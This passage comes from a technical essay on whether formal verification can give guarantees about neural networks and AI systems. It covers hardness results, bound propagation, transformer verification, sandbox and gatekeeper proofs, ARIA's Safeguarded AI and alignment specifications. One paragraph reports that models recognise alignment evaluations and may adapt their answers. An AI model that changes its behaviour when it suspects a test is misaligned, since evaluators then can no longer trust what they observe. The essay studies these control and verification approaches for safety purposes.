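Airbus will need regulators to accept such a network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning for the lower levels of automation. EASA reports that it also managed a two-year research project in which Airbus Protect and two partners looked for concrete ways to meet the agency's requirements.

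The US Federal Aviation Administration has also issued initial guidance. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the regulators' objectives include verification against a formal specification and evidence that a model is stable and robust across its entire operating domain. Local robustness around selected inputs would not be enough. The paper notes that researchers have proved selected properties of collision-avoidance networks but have not used formal verification to show that a network follows the intended policy at every point of a complete input grid.

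Detailed industry rules are still being developed. In 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, formed a joint committee on AI in aviation. Its main standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Airbus, Astrée's first customer, is helping to write the rules, since it and Thales provide the chairs of EUROCAE's working group.

The group opened a draft for public comment in August 2025, as announced in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's (2026) annual report, published that June, still lists the standard as under development. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information in June 2027, along with an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

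Network verification may have better timing than static analysis did. Astrée's first proofs came about a decade before aviation's guidance on formal methods took effect. A network verifier could arrive when regulators are already asking for formal evidence, which would give manufacturers a stronger reason to pay for it. However, this incentive applies to aircraft, and developers of general-purpose chatbots have no equivalent standard to meet.

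### A forecast for billions of parameters

Some researchers expect that it will become possible to prove properties of much larger models. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations*, a doctoral thesis mainly about attacks and defences, Maloyan (2026) predicts that "verification of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters". Maloyan's stated reason is that progress in scaling abstract interpretation "gives grounds for optimism".

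People who hold this view can extrapolate from real progress in neural network verification. Reluplex worked on networks with about 13,000 parameters in 2017, and the largest network in the 2026 competition results, VGG16, has 138 million. Singh and colleagues report that abstract domains can now handle realistic networks with millions of neurons or more than 100 layers. A further tenfold increase in network size would take verifiers past a billion parameters.

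But parameter counts are a poor way to forecast how hard language models will be to verify, since the tiny vision transformers in the same competition were harder to verify than VGG16. Transformers are much closer to language models, so the results on them should probably count for more.

Maloyan also acknowledges that abstract interpretation so far works only on small networks, and that nobody has an adequate mathematical model of the space of texts and changes in meaning. The thesis gives no date for the forecast, does not name the properties, and reports no verification results of its own. The prediction is believable for narrow properties, such as a classifier's answer staying the same when one input number changes slightly. It is much harder to support for a property such as never deceiving users, because progress in computing bounds does not provide a formal definition of deception.

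## The view that verification will stay with small networks and local properties

On a less hopeful reading, verifiers will keep improving, but only on small networks and small changes to single inputs, because the remaining obstacles are mathematical. Astrée's developers could remove a false alarm by designing a better abstract domain, but on this view many false alarms about large networks have no practical remedy. Several groups produced the theorems and measurements behind this view, and the comparison with Astrée is an inference from their work.

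### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT formulas into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with three literals each, where a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of the variables makes at least one literal true in every clause. No known method decides quickly, for every formula, whether it is satisfiable, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

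Let each variable be a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so that the negation of x is 1 − x. For a clause with literals $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, the network computes

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

In a network that encodes a 3-SAT formula, each clause's output is 1 if at least one of its literals is true and 0 if none is. The last layer adds the outputs of all n clauses, so the total reaches n exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. A verifier that could quickly decide, for every network, whether the output ever reaches n could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

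A specification can restrict an input to the range from 0 to 1, but it cannot directly exclude the values in between. This matters because setting every input to ½ makes every clause output 1, even if the formula is unsatisfiable. Katz and colleagues added neurons to exclude such values, with the condition

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\epsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1 + \epsilon) \le \epsilon.$$

Manino and colleagues noticed that every x from 0 to 1 meets this condition, so they replaced it with x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which holds only at 0 and 1. The theorem still holds, and they used the repaired encoding to generate 96 benchmark programs with up to 144 variables and 864 clauses.

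*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verifying several robustness properties of ReLU networks, both local and global, is co-NP-complete. A single input is enough to disprove such a property when it is false, but no known form of proof is always short when it is true.

Restricting the network's shape does not remove the worst case either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification stays NP-hard for narrow networks, which have few neurons per layer. The proof encodes the true or false values of all the variables in one number, using the base-4 digit 1 for true and 3 for false. "True, false, true" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 0.453125. However, each variable takes two bits, so a 32-bit floating-point input can hold only about a dozen. The result therefore matters less for networks on real hardware than for idealised ones.

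### How errors grow with depth

Real networks may never contain these puzzles, but approximate verifiers also lose precision on ordinary networks, especially deep ones. Suppose the layer from the earlier example, which turns $x_1$ and $x_2$ into $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, is applied repeatedly to inputs in [−1, 1]. Interval analysis doubles its computed ranges at every layer. The true ranges double only every second layer, because two layers together multiply both inputs by 2. After 20 layers, each true range is [−1,024, 1,024], while each computed range is about [−1,000,000, 1,000,000].

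Linear bounds avoid this particular error but need more memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to reduce the memory needed on each GPU by dividing the work between two. Their first method, tensor parallelism, groups layers into pairs called "sharded zones" and gives each GPU half of every weight matrix in a zone. The verifier must know the range of a ReLU's input to enclose the ReLU between two lines. Computing that range with linear bounds inside a zone would require extra communication between the GPUs, so the method uses plain intervals there.

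They compared the resulting output bounds with those from a single GPU that used linear bounds throughout. The networks have 256 neurons per layer.

| Network | Sharded zones | Difference in lower bound | Difference in upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, PyTorch | 1 | 0.00000003 | 0.00000003 |
| 2 layers, competition | 1 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| 4 layers, PyTorch | 2 | 2.51 | 2.49 |
| 4 layers, competition | 2 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
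| 6 layers, competition | 3 | 792 | 750 |

All of these bounds are sound. With one zone, no ReLU needs an interval bound, so the only difference is rounding. On the competition networks, going from two zones to three multiplies the error in the lower bound by 140.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of depth, because the number of zones rises with the number of layers and each network has its own weights. It also measures how much precision intervals lose compared with linear bounds, which are themselves wider than the true range. But the theory does predict rapid growth, with interval width increasing roughly as $\rho^k$, where k is the depth and ρ is the growth rate (the spectral radius) of the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, ρ is 2.

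On a network with one very wide layer, tensor parallelism did reduce peak memory use, from 26.8 GB on a single GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's second method, fully sharded data parallelism, stores half of each weight matrix on each GPU and reassembles the matrix just before using it. It gave exactly the same bounds as a single GPU and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

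That saving disappears in branch and bound, where the verifier stores an adjustable slope for every neuron in every case it is examining. For one six-layer network, the weights took 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB, so dividing the weights between GPUs saved nothing and added 4 MB of overhead per GPU. A vision transformer with only 75,000 parameters needed about 1 GB on each GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin want to divide the slopes next. That is ordinary engineering and will probably work, but it would not reduce the number of cases.

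### What better bounds cannot achieve

Several theorems limit what a verifier can prove without splitting the problem into cases. The simplest concerns intervals. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, with a negative label at −2, a positive label at 0 and a negative label at 2. A perfectly robust classifier gives each point's label to everything less than 1 away from it. Such networks exist, and one of them computes

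$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

which is 1 − |x|. But on the range [−r, r], interval analysis lets both ReLUs reach r at once and gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r. It therefore proves robustness around 0 only for r below ½.

Mirman and colleagues considered three points on a line, with labels that change at −1 and 1. They proved that interval analysis cannot prove any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, robust around all three points at every radius below 1. A continuous classifier must equal zero at both −1 and 1, and the output interval computed for some smaller range strictly between them then also includes zero.

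The theorem leaves room for networks that come close. For example,

$$g(x) = 1 - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9) - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 0.9)$$

is flat around 0 and then falls steeply. Intervals prove it robust at all three points for any radius below 0.95, and a steeper version gets closer still to 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, cite a general result of this kind. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any error tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function so that its interval bounds are also correct to within that tolerance. The result does not guarantee that the network is small or that training will find it. Mirman and colleagues also cite a proof that converting an arbitrary network into such a form is NP-hard.

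Tighter relaxations have limits of their own. The tightest convex region around a single ReLU is a triangle, with the two lower lines 0 and b and one upper line. Baader and colleagues studied whether a verifier that uses this triangle for each neuron can ever analyse the larger of two numbers exactly. The obvious network computes

$$\max(x, y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y).$$

With x and y in [0, 1], the triangle lets ReLU(x − y) reach (x − y + 1)/2. The upper bound on the maximum is then (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, although the true limit is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no other finite ReLU network for this function gives exact bounds on every box. Yet the function never decreases when an input rises, so evaluating it at two corners of the box gives the exact range. Splitting the box along the line x = y would also remove the error.

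Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that zonotopes, CROWN, DeepPoly and several other methods all approximate the same optimum, which comes from enclosing each layer's nonlinear function in the tightest possible convex region. They also proved that a dual formulation of the original problem gives the same bound. Computing this optimum for image classifiers took more than 22 CPU-years, and it certified the classifiers against only slightly larger changes to the images than an existing fast method did. The smallest changes that an attack needed to fool the networks were consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified ones. Some of that gap may be due to the attack, since a better one might succeed with smaller changes.

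The barrier applies to methods that enclose each nonlinear function separately. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it with a tighter relaxation of single neurons, and other methods relax several neurons together. But *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that these joint relaxations are also incomplete, however much computation they use. They become complete if the verifier can also rewrite the network as an equivalent one or divide the input region.

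Together, these theorems explain why the best verifiers combine relaxations with branch and bound. They also strengthen the pessimistic case, because a fast relaxation cannot prove some true properties, and the branch-and-bound search needed to prove them may take exponential time.

### Why attention is harder

Language models consist largely of attention layers. An attention head computes a query q for the current token (a word or word fragment), and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each token it can look at. It scores each token by multiplying its key by the query, converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, and returns the weighted average of the values:

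$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

Here d is the length of the query. The query, the keys and the values all vary with the input, and the head multiplies them together.

The softmax has turned out to be manageable, although it looks like the worst part of this calculation. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to compute the tightest bound that a verifier can get from separate ranges for the scores. The method certified more inputs than earlier methods on small attention models for images. Any tighter bound has to use information about how the scores depend on each other and on the values.

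In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) traces the difficulty to the product of query and key. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find a head's exact worst case in polynomial time, but if the query can also vary, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. Once the scores can move by more than a constant amount, even approximating the worst case is intractable. A fixed query is not very realistic for a language model, because the current token is usually one of those that can change. Ataei does give an exact method for a varying query when the changes are limited to a list of token substitutions, such as synonyms.

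A product of two numbers shows what a verifier has to deal with. If q and k both lie in [−1, 1], then

$$qk \le q - k + 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad qk \le k - q + 1.$$

Suppose the verifier needs an upper bound on qk + q − k. The first inequality gives 5, while the second gives 1, which is exact. For some other expressions, the first gives the tighter bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) mixes the two inequalities and optimises the proportions by gradient descent, much as α-CROWN optimises the slopes for a ReLU. The previous leading method always used the first inequality.

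Liu and colleagues tested this on ten models that classify the sentiment of sentences. Eight were encoders with one to six layers and a hidden size of 512, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language encoder with four layers. In each of 1,400 tasks, they measured how large a change to the numbers encoding one word the verifier could certify. The new method was about as good as the old one with one layer, but it certified changes up to 3.6 times as large with six layers and up to about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. These ratios measure progress in precision, but not how often the certified region is large enough to contain a real synonym.

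Ataei tested the new bounds on GPT-2 small, a real language model with 12 blocks of 12 attention heads each. The bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. However, Ataei bounded each head separately. A proof about the model's answer would have to carry bounds through every layer of all 12 blocks, and errors could accumulate. On complete transformers, the clearest proof rate is still α,β-CROWN's 123 out of 200 on the competition's small vision models.

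Theoretical results on whole transformers are also discouraging. Sälzer and colleagues found that the satisfiability problem for transformers remains undecidable even if arithmetic precision grows only logarithmically with input length, though it is decidable if that length is bounded.

### Verifiers that can only query the model

All the methods so far read the network's weights, but an outside auditor may only be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of queries a sound verifier needs with this access is, in the worst case, proportional to the number of possible inputs.

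Suppose the verifier declares a property proved after querying all but one of the inputs. Another model could give the same answers to every query but violate the property on the remaining input. The verifier could not distinguish the two models, so it would wrongly declare the property proved for the second.

The number of possible text inputs of a given length is the vocabulary size raised to the power of that length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. An auditor who can only query the model can therefore estimate how often it misbehaves on some distribution of texts, but cannot prove that it never does.

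The bound does not apply to a verifier that can read the weights. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest avoiding it by restricting the inputs to a structured set and replacing the model with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that existing tools can analyse. Their construction approximates a one-layer transformer. It starts from a table with a row and a column for every text up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries, so the method as described would work only for tiny vocabularies.

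### The reply from program analysis

Defenders of verification have a good answer to the hardness theorems, which is that they cover only the worst case. Finding run-time errors in programs is undecidable, which is worse than NP-complete, yet Astrée succeeded on the narrow class of flight-control programs. Networks trained in practice may also be much easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues found that their verifier often did not need to split ReLUs at all. Salman and colleagues cite work in which exact verification was fast on networks trained with a relaxation and much slower on normally trained ones.

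How fast errors grow with depth can also depend on the choice of domain. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies networks that read a text one token at a time and carry forward a state of fixed size. One of its examples rotates and shrinks a two-number state at each step, then adds an input of size at most ε. The true state always stays within 5ε of zero, but the interval bound grows by about 20% per step and exceeds 200 million times ε after 100 steps. Using disks instead of intervals keeps the bound below 5ε, because disks do not get wider when they rotate. Feret's ellipses solved much the same problem for digital filters in Astrée.

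In Mamba, a language-model architecture, the state does not rotate, and plain intervals lose no precision when the state is carried from one step to the next, though they still lose precision when used to compute the numbers that control each step. Xie and Alanwar derived certificates that hold for contexts of any length, and verified some on small models. But when the certificates had to cover every context made from a given set of tokens, they were informative mainly for a single repeated token.

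So the hardness theorems alone are weak evidence that verification will stall. The pessimistic case is stronger for broad properties, because relaxations work best on narrow ranges. If q and k range over [−r, r], the inequalities above overestimate their product by r² at the centre, so a range ten times as wide makes the error a hundred times as large. The error in Ataei's guarantee also shrinks with the square of the permitted change, so the guarantee is very useful for local robustness but doesn't help much with a property that must hold for every input.

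Splitting a wide region into narrow pieces is as infeasible for text as for images, because GPT-2 small represents each token with 768 numbers. A proof over all texts would need a compact description that covers the whole region at once, like Feret's ellipse. Complexity theory cannot settle whether trained models have enough structure for such descriptions, so this has to be tested empirically.

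## The view that proofs will cover the system around the model

On this view, proofs will cover the software around a large model and some small neural networks that control equipment, but not the large model itself. The model runs on ordinary software that determines which files it can read, which machines it can reach and whose data it receives. Astrée's record applies most directly to programs like these, because people write them and engineers know how to state many of their properties.

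Recent results fit this forecast well. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced that Amazon's cloud business had put a formally verified component into its Graviton5 servers to keep customers' virtual machines apart. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the machine code of the library behind the Signal messaging protocol. The proof is about 6.5 million lines long and rests on about 26,000 lines of definitions that people have to trust. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

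### Proofs that hold for any model

Airbus engineers could declare a sensor's full hardware range instead of trusting its readings. A verifier can do the same for a language model by treating it as an unknown program that may output any text.

Suppose an AI agent has to request every file through a small program that grants only requests for files inside one folder. To prove that the agent never reads a file outside that folder, a verifier has to analyse the program and the operating system beneath it, but not the agent. The proof covers every possible request, so it holds for a model of any size, including one that is trying to escape.

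This is probably the strongest argument for the view, because it shows how to get a guarantee about a large model's effects without bounding any of its neurons. But the guarantee covers only effects that the surrounding software can recognise and block, so the agent could still put insecure code in its own folder or lie to the person it is working for.

### Keystone

Keystone, a project at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, aims to verify the software that serves language models to users. It began in 2026 with money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Donaldson (2026), a project member, had turned from formal methods to software testing after years of struggling to make proofs scale, but now argues that serving software is an appealing target because its specification is unusually clean for a large system.

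A transformer's output is a mathematical function of its weights w and the preceding tokens x. If we call this function F, and call the software's output Serve, the aim is to prove

$$\mathrm{Serve}(w, x) = F(w, x) \quad \text{for all } w \text{ and } x.$$

A program that followed the definition of F step by step would be easy to verify but far too slow. Keystone targets the optimisations that make serving fast. Paged attention stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in blocks scattered around GPU memory, so an error in the table of addresses could mix one user's text into another's answer. Prefix caching reuses stored results when two requests begin with the same text, which is correct only if the beginnings match. Continuous batching processes many requests together and lets new ones join as others finish, but a user's answer must not depend on who else is in the batch. Rounding complicates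 the equation, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The specification will have to fix the order or allow a small error.

The weights are an input to this specification, so a single proof could cover every model with the same architecture, however many parameters it has. Keystone therefore avoids the scaling problems of neural network verifiers. But for the same reason, its proof holds for bad weights as well as good ones. If w is the weights of a model that deceives its users, then F(w, x) is a deceptive answer, and the verified software will output exactly that answer.

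A user would also want to know that the provider ran the promised weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype for proving this. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to a model, then attaches to each response a proof that this model produced it. This would expose a routing service that secretly substituted a cheaper model. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Like Keystone, FlashProve authenticates the computation but does not show whether the answer is honest or harmful.

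### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious plan to extend proofs from the software to its effects on the outside world. In this plan, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

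The world model need not be a single prediction. Let W be a set of possible worlds, each with its own probabilities. A typical guarantee would then be

$$\Pr\nolimits_{v}(\text{harm}) \le p \quad \text{for every } v \in W.$$

W has the same role as the over-wide set A in program analysis. The proof applies to reality only if W includes a world that behaves like the real one. A larger W makes this more likely but also makes the proof harder.

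The large model can stay unproved here too, if a verified component, which advocates call a gatekeeper, checks its decisions before they take effect. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the current thesis of an ARIA programme on these ideas, describes one arrangement with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller.

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 65 metres from a stationary obstacle. The backup controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. Once a second, the monitor accepts the main controller's proposal only if the car could still stop before the obstacle after following it.

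- If the main controller proposes holding its speed, the car will be 45 metres from the obstacle a second later and will need 40 metres to stop. The monitor accepts.
- If it proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the car will be 44 metres away at 22 metres per second and will need 48.4 metres. The monitor refuses, and the backup brakes.

Every accepted decision leaves enough room to brake, so the car never hits the obstacle. The proof uses the equations of motion and the monitor's rule but no facts about the main controller, which could be a network with billions of parameters.

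### Small neural controllers in a closed loop

The verifier can sometimes analyse the controller too, if it is small. Astrée's developers left this kind of closed-loop analysis to future research. An annual competition now tests tools for verifying neural controllers, and four tools attempted 12 benchmarks in this year's edition (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

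The tools compute a set that contains every state the machine can reach. They pass the current set through the network to bound its commands, pass the commands through the machine's equations to get the next set, and repeat. Errors can build up quickly, as a small example shows. Let the state be a single number x, which the controller is supposed to bring to zero:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x + 0.5u.$$

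Since u is just −x, each step halves x. If x starts in [−1, 1], plain intervals put u in [−1, 1] and the next state in [−1.5, 1.5]. The range grows by half at every step and reaches about ±58 after ten. Linear bounds on the two ReLUs instead give

$$-x - 0.5 \;\le\; u \;\le\; -x + 0.5.$$

Substituting this into the equation for the next state cancels half of x and leaves the range [−0.75, 0.75]. After ten steps the range is about ±0.06. The true range is ±0.001, but the linear bounds are tight enough to prove that the controller works. CROWN-Reach, one of the four tools, combines linear bounds from the CROWN family with polynomial approximations of the machine's motion for this reason.

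The benchmarks below give an idea of the scale. The last column is the number of times the controller acts during the period the proof has to cover.

| Benchmark | State variables | Controller | Requirement | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead begins to brake | 50 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 hidden layers of 20 neurons | Reach a target region within 5 s | 10 |
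| Simple vehicle steering to a point | 4 | 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | Reach a target region within 10 s | 50 |

A fourth benchmark puts nine small collision-avoidance networks in a loop with two aircraft and a pilot. All 12 benchmarks are the same as in 2025. Sasaki and colleagues do not rank the four tools, and direct comparison would be difficult. Immrax treats the controller as reacting continuously, but in the benchmarks it acts only at fixed intervals. CORA handles most of the benchmarks automatically. It first simulates random runs to look for a violation, then tries to find a proof if it finds no violation.

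These requirements are more useful than local robustness because they concern what a machine does over time. But they usually cover a small set of starting states. The steering benchmark starts from a box 0.05 wide in each direction of position and 0.01 wide in heading and speed. It would take about 20 billion proofs with boxes of that size to cover every position within 10 units of the origin in each direction, every heading, and every speed from 0 to 2. A verifier could use larger boxes wherever its bounds stay tight, but a global guarantee is still much harder than the benchmark, even with four state variables.

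### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and is due to run from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that the Guaranteed Safe AI approach could work in practice. ARIA's *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025) describes a planned secure facility in which a contained frontier model would produce narrower applications, each with a mathematical guarantee for its context of use. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on such guarantees for safety-critical applications.

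ARIA has since abandoned much of this plan. It cancelled the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million for it into mathematical tools. It also dropped a second round of funding for applications in the physical world, although the existing projects will finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists eight cybersecurity projects totalling £22 million, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Keystone's money comes from the same cybersecurity call. David Dalrymple, who launched the programme, became its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

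Ammann gives two reasons for the change. Frontier AI advanced faster than the programme had expected, and an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA adds that events disproved its hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can run a similar model without one.

The programme's work so far is mostly theory and preparation. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects meant to produce a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built models of their processes, but ARIA's account of the project mentions no certified controller in use. Galois, a formal methods company, is developing a test of how well AI systems reason about code.

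ARIA has moved towards software, where the history of verification was already encouraging, so we will probably learn less from the programme about whether world models can work. I don't read the change as evidence that they failed, because ARIA's stated reasons concern timing and politics. Ammann still hopes to reach power grids, medical devices and other physical systems later.

### The world-model objection

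The main objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that a proof about the physical or social world is only as good as its world model. The C standard defines what a division does, but no comparable document defines how a road, a cell or a crowd behaves. The car in the earlier example can brake at 5 metres per second squared. On ice it might brake at only 2, and would then need 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The monitor would accept decisions that lead to a crash, although every step of the proof would still be valid.

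The competition's benchmarks include such assumptions. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead brakes in one prescribed way, so a proof doesn't cover harder braking. The collision-avoidance benchmark assumes that the other aircraft holds its course and that the pilot follows advice according to fixed rules.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers several such criticisms and singles out two critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that proposals that depend on modelling biology would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The function of much human RNA is still unknown, and a model would also need quantum chemistry.

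Martínez Suñé, who works on ARIA's programme, objected to Dickson's description of the approach as promising failure rates of 0%, since a specification can instead set a limit on the probability of harm. That is correct, but the main problem remains because the probabilities also come from the world model. If the model assigns ice a probability of one in a million and the true probability is one in a hundred, the calculated risk could be too low by a factor of 10,000.

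A better reply is to make the world model deliberately broad. If the model allows for braking as weak as 1 metre per second squared, the monitor's proof also covers ice. But the car may then travel at no more than about 11 metres per second when it is 65 metres from an obstacle, compared with 25 under the original assumption. Most of this caution is unnecessary on a dry road. It resembles a false alarm in Astrée, except that it slows the user on every trip, and better engineering can remove it only by finding out more about the road.

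The system can also check its assumptions while it runs. Ammann's thesis includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model and flag any mismatch. A commenter on Ammann's reply calls this an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. I think that goes too far, because a guarantee that holds under stated conditions is still a guarantee, and it makes sense to check those conditions. The check does have to come early enough for the system to respond, since a car that detects ice only when it brakes may already be too close to stop in time.

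These replies work best for machines with a few measurable quantities and well-understood physics, and are much weaker for people. Another commenter asks how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. In the simplest sound model, a user could believe or do anything after reading any sentence. No proof could then show that a sentence is harmless, so a gatekeeper would have to block every conversation. With a narrower model, the gatekeeper could permit some conversations, but nobody knows how to show that such a model includes all the ways real people react.

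Ammann answers that people would not interact with the AI directly and would receive only its checked outputs, such as a controller or a verified program, partly because the approach is meant for systems that could exploit human psychology. The commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work this would still allow. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but considers it uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI, and no substitute for work on AI safety. People use a chatbot or an advisory assistant for the conversation itself, so keeping them away from the model would remove most of the product's value.

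## Whether alignment properties can be written for a verifier

The C standard already defined run-time errors, so Astrée's developers did not have to. Nobody has written an equivalent standard for alignment. To verify that a language model never deceives its users, someone would first have to define deception precisely enough for software to check, and other people would have to agree that the definition matched what they meant by the word.

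Proof is attractive here because testing is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that suspects a test may still behave as it normally would, but evaluators can no longer assume so. A proof over all inputs would avoid this problem because it would cover every input, whether or not it looks like a test.

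Verifiers already handle several kinds of specification that require more of a network than local robustness does. Each includes part of what an alignment property would need.

### Rules for a range of situations

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have the oldest specifications in the field. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote them, according to Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. Property 3, for example, applies when another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards the network's own aircraft. In that situation the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so the engineers could describe the situation as a box B with a range for each input. The network recommends the action with the lowest score, which makes the property

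$$\forall x \in B:\quad \min_{j \ne \text{clear}} f_j(x) < f_{\text{clear}}(x).$$

These networks have 13,000 parameters each, and the best current tools settle every ACAS Xu property in the annual competition.

Tools read such properties in a common format, VNN-LIB. The file describes a violation, and the tool either finds an input that fits the description or proves that none exists. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the one-line formula for local robustness takes a couple of thousand lines in this format for a small image. Alignment would be hard to specify even in a more concise format. Property 3 is easy to trust because every input has a physical meaning, so a pilot could judge from the box whether it describes the right situation.

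### Certificates for every state

Property 3 covers part of the input space and one decision at a time. A safety certificate covers every state of a machine and all later times. It is a function V of the machine's state x. If g(x) is the state one step later, the certificate has to satisfy two conditions:

$$V(x) \le 0 \Rightarrow x \text{ is allowed}, \qquad V(x) \le 0 \Rightarrow V(g(x)) \le 0.$$

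If V is at or below zero when the machine starts, V stays at or below zero, so the machine never enters a forbidden state. V serves the same purpose as a loop invariant in a program.

The car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared has a simple certificate. If d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed, let V = v²/10 − d, the stopping distance minus the distance available. V ≤ 0 means that the car has room to stop. After a second of braking, the speed is v − 5 and the distance is d − v + 2.5, so the new value is

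$$\frac{(v-5)^2}{10} - (d - v + 2.5) = \frac{v^2}{10} - d.$$

V has not changed, so a braking car that has enough room continues to have enough room. (If v is below 5 the car stops within the second, and V again stays the same.)

In the competition benchmark cersyve, a neural network computes V, and the verifier must check both conditions over the whole bounded state space. Ladner and colleagues describe nine control tasks with two to six state variables. The networks have the machine's motion and its controller built in, and contain 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. On the regular track, which includes cersyve, α,β-CROWN failed on nine instances outside image classification, so it probably settled most of these certificates.

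This is a global property, as an alignment property would have to be. The engineer still has to supply a model of how the machine moves and a list of forbidden states. For the car, a collision is d < 0. For a chatbot, the state would have to include what the user believes, and nobody knows how to write an inequality for a false belief that the chatbot has caused.

### Comparing two runs

Some useful properties avoid the need to define good behaviour, because they only compare one output with another. Monotonicity requires that a larger input never gives a smaller output. Equivalence requires two networks f and g to give nearly the same output:

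$$x \le x' \Rightarrow f(x) \le f(x'), \qquad |f(x) - g(x)| \le \delta.$$

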